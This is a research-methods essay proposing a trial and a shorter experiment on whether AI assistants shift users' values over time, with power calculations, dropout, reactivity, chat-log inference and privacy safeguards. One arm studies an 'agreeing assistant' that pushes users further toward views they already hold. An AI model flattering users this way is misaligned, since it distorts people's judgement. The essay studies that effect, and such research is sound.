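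Answers can also change when values do not. Some people start giving higher ratings to everything, which mean-centring corrects, but others come to read a question differently. In *AI and My Values*, participants saw how an AI had answered the PVQ-RR on their behalf and why. Several decided that they had misunderstood some of the questions, and one would now have answered as the AI did. Months of conversation could similarly change what people understand by "success". Vecchione tested for measurement invariance, that is, whether the questionnaire works the same way each time. If ratings for one portrait about achievement rise while those for the other two stay the same, people have more likely changed how they read that portrait than how much they value achievement.

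### A six-month trial

Nobody has run a trial like the one proposed here. Researchers would recruit adults who already use an assistant several times a week, and randomly assign those who consent to one of four groups:

- a **neutral assistant**, which supports the user's thinking without recommending anything
- an **agreeing assistant**, which supports the user's views
- a **clarifying assistant**, which asks what the user values on each side of a decision
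- **reduced use**, in which people limit themselves to, say, two short sessions a week

People in the first three groups would use their assistant for whatever they liked. All versions should run on the same model, and if the company updates it, everyone should switch on the same day.

| Time | What participants do |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | Full PVQ-RR, a short essay on a set dilemma, decisions about real money |
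| Months 2 and 4 | A 19-portrait short form |
| Month 6 | Everything from the start again, with new dilemmas |
| Month 12 | The same again, six months after the assigned styles end |

The new dilemmas should concern subjects that participants have never discussed with the assistant, such as whether an orchestra should dismiss a loyal violinist whose playing has declined. Participants then couldn't repeat conclusions they remembered, as they could in the experiments by Lyu and Teng and their colleagues. Some dilemmas could come in the paired versions used for process dissociation, to measure separately how much people rely on rules and on consequences. That method can't distinguish adherence to a moral rule from a general reluctance to act, so in other dilemmas, following the rule should require action.

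If all three assistants changed people's values equally compared with reduced use, regular use would matter but the assistant's style would not. If only the agreeing assistant had a different effect, its maker would know to change how it agrees with users. Comparing the three styles gives clearer evidence than comparing regular with reduced use, because people on reduced use know which group they are in and will fill the time with something else.

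An assistant that agrees with its users can push them in opposite directions without changing the average. Researchers should therefore also check whether people with the agreeing assistant moved further in the direction they already leaned than people with the neutral assistant. Regression to the mean should be the same in both groups, so it should not explain a difference between them.

### How many people it would take

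A sensible target is an average difference of *d* = 0.1 between two groups. This is only about 0.08 points on the scale for personal focus, but the average could also be this size if one user in ten moved by a full standard deviation and the rest did not move.

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people needed is:

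People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − *r*²) ÷ *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power, while *r* is the correlation between people's scores before and after the trial. Much of the difference between people's final scores existed before the trial, and adjusting for their first scores removes that part of the noise. Each group needs about 1,570 people without first scores, where *r* is set to 0, but only about 660 with a correlation of 0.76.

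In the preliminary study by Rahman and colleagues, 100 people completed all three short forms in one sitting, and the average correlation between the forms was 0.76. Because the forms were completed together, this is weak evidence of how well scores agree after six months. The table shows results for other correlations.

| Correlation | Source | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Short forms in one sitting | 660 |
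| 0.71 | Lowest correlation over about 100 days in Vecchione's study | 780 |
| 0.56 | Earlier studies, after one to two years | 1,080 |
| 0.26 | Power alone, after two years in Australia | 1,460 |
| 0 | No first questionnaire | 1,570 |

The Australian figure, which Smallenbroek and colleagues cite, is a reason for caution in studying single values. Power belongs to self-enhancement, the group of values that rose most in the advice experiment, but a baseline score for power would help very little in measuring a change. The full questionnaire would help at the main tests because its 57 portraits measure the four larger groups of values more precisely than 19 portraits do.

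### Dropout and repeated questions

A trial also has to recruit extra people because some will drop out. If each of the four groups needs 1,080 people at the end and a quarter drop out, the researchers must start with 1,440 per group, or 5,760 in all. A year-long trial may lose more than a quarter. In Vecchione's study, 17% of participants did not provide complete data after only 100 days.

When a study compares groups assigned to different assistants, it is worse for different kinds of people to drop out of each group than for many people to drop out overall. Suppose people who dislike being agreed with stop using an assistant that tends to agree with them, and also stop answering surveys. The people left in that group will be those who don't mind being agreed with, and their values may differ from the other groups' for that reason alone. Researchers should keep surveying people who stop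 using their assigned assistant, and count them in their original group.

Being asked about values could itself change them. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, pooled 43 trials with about 104,000 people and found that answering questions changed health behaviour by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, more than half the effect the proposed trial is designed to detect. However, the six trials with preregistered plans showed no effect (−0.02), and behaviour such as flossing is very different from values. Pew Research Center (2021) found little sign that repeated surveys had changed the members of its US panel, apart from a slight rise in voter registration.

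If every group answers the same questions at the same times, an effect of the questions alone will cancel out, unless the questions affect people in the same way as the assistant. French, Miles and colleagues (2021) warn in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* that this overlap can make an effective treatment look useless, because the control group gets part of the treatment too. A values questionnaire and the clarifying assistant both have people consider what matters to them, so the assistant might seem to have no effect when the questionnaire had already produced that effect in everyone.

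One remedy is the Solomon design, in which half of each group skips the first questionnaire. If the assistant has the same effect on both halves, the questionnaire is probably harmless. Because this design is expensive, French and colleagues recommend it only where there are several reasons to expect a problem. They also mention dropping the first questionnaire for everyone and using larger groups, which for the proposed trial would mean about 1,570 people per group instead of 1,080. A compromise is to ask as little as possible. For example, only a random subset needs to answer questions about trust or shared reality, and newsletters can keep participants in touch with the study between surveys.

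### Separating what users write from what they read

The six-month trial could show that an assistant changes values, but not whether the change comes from its replies or from a self-effect. For this, a shorter experiment could vary whether users write out their views and whether the assistant replies. Each participant would choose a decision they are facing and spend ten minutes in one of four ways:

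| | Assistant replies | No replies |
|---|---|---|
| **User writes** | An ordinary conversation with a neutral assistant | The user writes about the decision in a series of empty boxes |
| **User does not write** | The user reads replies written for someone facing a similar decision | The user solves puzzles |

All participants would complete a values questionnaire before the task, immediately after it, and two weeks later. The next table shows invented average shifts in personal focus, relative to the participants who solved puzzles.

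| Wrote and got replies | Only wrote | Only read replies | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | A self-effect, to which the replies add nothing |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | The replies change values, and writing adds nothing |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Writing and reading both contribute |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | It takes an exchange, perhaps because users see their own view confirmed |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | The replies undo the self-effect, perhaps by raising the other side |
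| 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect, or one too small to detect |

The result in the fourth row would be ambiguous because replies written for somebody else fit the reader's situation less well. An extra group could use a form to enter the facts of their decision, such as the salary and the distance, without giving an opinion or arguing for anything. The assistant could then reply to their actual situation.

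Distinguishing the third row from the fourth means testing whether replies have a larger effect on people who write than on people who don't. That takes twice as many people per group as a simple comparison of two groups. To detect a difference of *d* = 0.25, about half the largest shift in the advice experiment, researchers would need roughly 210 people per group if the first and second scores correlate at 0.76. This short experiment is far more manageable than the long trial, so it would make sense to run it first and drop from the long trial any style that seems to have no effect.

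### Surveys, real choices and friends

Questionnaires such as the PVQ-RR cover all the values in Schwartz's circle and allow comparison with earlier research, but they depend on people knowing and admitting what they care about. One participant in *AI and My Values* thought people use such surveys to make themselves feel better, and another said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. These habits do little harm in a study of change if they stay constant. The greater danger is that an assistant changes how people like to describe themselves without changing their values.

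Participants in an online study might have the assistant fill in the questionnaire. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found few such answers, mostly from a small number of people, but a trial that recruits regular AI users should still check for them.

Choices that involve real money are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire. At each main test, participants could receive a small sum to divide among themselves, a local hospice and a nature charity. A single donation is a crude measure, because it also depends on how much money someone has that month and whether they think the charity does good work. An assistant may have changed that belief without changing the person's values. Several decisions about different causes would be a better measure.

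Vecchione used an easier substitute, asking people how often in the past three months they had done each of 24 things when they had the chance, such as caring for a sick friend or obeying traffic rules when breaking them would be safe. People whose conservation or openness values had risen reported more of the matching behaviour, even after he allowed for their initial values. This suggests that changes in questionnaire scores can correspond to differences in everyday behaviour. However, the same people reported both their values and their behaviour, so a change in how they saw themselves could have affected both answers.

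A friend or relative could rate how well each portrait fits the participant, without knowing which assistant the participant has. Friends see behaviour that no questionnaire covers. But they may be slow to notice a change, their own values may shift, and the study would miss people who have nobody to nominate. If an agreeing assistant leads participants to confide less in friends, those friends will also know them less well by the end of the study.

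None of these measures is good enough on its own. A rise in achievement scores would be much more convincing if the participant also kept more of the money and a sister noticed the difference.

### Reading values from chat logs

A company already has its users' conversations, so instead of giving them questionnaires, it could try to use an AI to infer their values from what they type. *AI and My Values* tested how well this works. Its 20 participants, all in their twenties and recruited through the researchers' own networks, chatted with a friendly bot called Day on at least six occasions, over 24 days on average, and sent it about 159 messages each. An AI then predicted each person's answers to the PVQ-RR.

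The AI gave the same rating as the person for 30% of the portraits and came within one point for 64%. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing on a six-point scale comes within one point up to half the time, and always guessing 5 would do so whenever someone answered 4, 5 or 6. In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 people preferred the chart of values from their own survey to the AI's version.

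The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One man rated the importance of his country's security 5, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Another rated wanting to be wealthy 5, but the AI gave it 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab. *Value Faces* (2026) partly avoids the first kind of mistake by letting the AI enter "no data" when a conversation contains no evidence about a value.

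The first man then read the AI's explanation that he didn't think about national security, and said, "Wait, this one is really true." Seeing such a profile may cause the value drift that researchers find, so they should not show profiles to participants until the study is over.

### Changed topics and changed listeners

Tracking change in a user's values is even harder than scoring them once. If the AI that scores the conversations always underrates tradition by the same amount, the error cancels out when two scores are compared. But errors that depend on the topic do not cancel out if the user's topics change. Suppose a user's conversations about work score 4 for achievement and those about family score 2. If work falls from 80% of the conversations to 40%, the average drops from 3.6 to 2.8, even though the user's ambition has not changed.

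The topics people discuss with chatbots can change considerably over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* analyzed 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, drawn from ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people. Conversations with GPT-4o were 52% less likely to be about programming than those with the earlier GPT-3.5, and 33% more likely to be about health. The share of users who revealed personal information in a given month rose from 60–70% to over 90%, and the share who at times treated ChatGPT as a companion rose from about 40% to nearly 70%. An AI looking for values in these histories would probably find growing concern for health, family and friendship, but the users may have cared about these all along and only later started mentioning them to a chatbot.

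Researchers could correct for topic by comparing only conversations on the same subject, but this could hide the change they are looking for, because people choose topics partly according to their values. For example, someone who no longer cares about their career may stop discussing it.

Audience tuning, in which people adjust what they say to suit their listener, causes a similar problem. A user may sound more ambitious when talking to an assistant that praises ambition, and the logs would appear to show a change in values when only the user's tone had changed. Randomly assigning users to different assistant styles does not solve this, because the style can itself affect what users bring up and how they phrase it.

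Users' messages in a log include some words they didn't write, because people paste in drafts that an assistant has polished. *Whose Values?* (2025) cites research in which comments rewritten by AI expressed less conservation and more benevolence and universalism than the originals.

The essay in the proposed trial avoids most of these problems. Everyone writes about the same dilemma, without AI, for a reader whose opinion they don't know, and the raters don't know who had which assistant or when each essay was written. Logs are more useful for explaining a change than for proving that it happened. Researchers can use them to check whether someone whose priorities shifted had spent months on one unresolved conflict, and whether the assistant kept bringing up one side of it.

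One advantage of donated histories is that people wrote most of the messages before they knew a researcher would read them. But donors are unusual. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required donors to have at least 100 conversations. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated chats tended to confide more in their chatbot than those who refused, and to use it less intensively. Many donors also don't donate again. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* recontacted 767 people who had donated their histories earlier in the year, and 425 provided new ones.

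### Protecting the participants

A developer's study would combine sensitive records of private conversations with a profile of what each person cares about, which is also sensitive. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 35% of conversations contained personal data. European law gives special protection to some of what people tell chatbots, including information about their health, religion, politics and sexual orientation. Seventeen of the 20 participants in *AI and My Values* worried about companies using AI to build profiles of people's values. Users also talk about other people, such as a partner or mother, who have not consented to the use of their information.

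Sharma and colleagues protected Claude's users partly by not linking conversations from the same person, but a study of drift has to link them. Consent should therefore be explicit and separate from the ordinary terms of service. Participants should know that the company will vary how their assistant behaves, that this might affect their values, and that it will link their chats to their survey answers. The researchers can withhold which direction they expect values to shift. Rahman and colleagues told participants only afterwards that the study had tracked their values, which is easier to defend in a half-hour study than in one that lasts six months.

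The study could then limit who sees participants' data. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, participants exported their chats with a browser tool that ran on their own computers, and could delete passages before sending them. Other teams strip out names automatically. A developer could go further and rate the conversations inside its own systems, store the scores under random codes, and give outside researchers the scores without the text. It should promise not to use the profiles for advertising, personalisation or training, and should delete them by a fixed date. An independent board should be able to stop the trial if one of the assistants seems to be harming people.

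Publishing only summaries does not guarantee privacy. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that groups similar conversations, discards groups with too few users and has a model remove any summaries that contain private details. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) shows how an attacker might still extract private information from such summaries. *Clio* explains that its detailed written descriptions make mathematical guarantees of privacy difficult. Numbers are easier to protect, so a study of value drift that released only group averages could use differential privacy, which adds enough random noise that nobody can tell from the results whether a particular person took part. With more than a thousand people in each group, the noise could be small enough to leave an effect of 0.1 visible.
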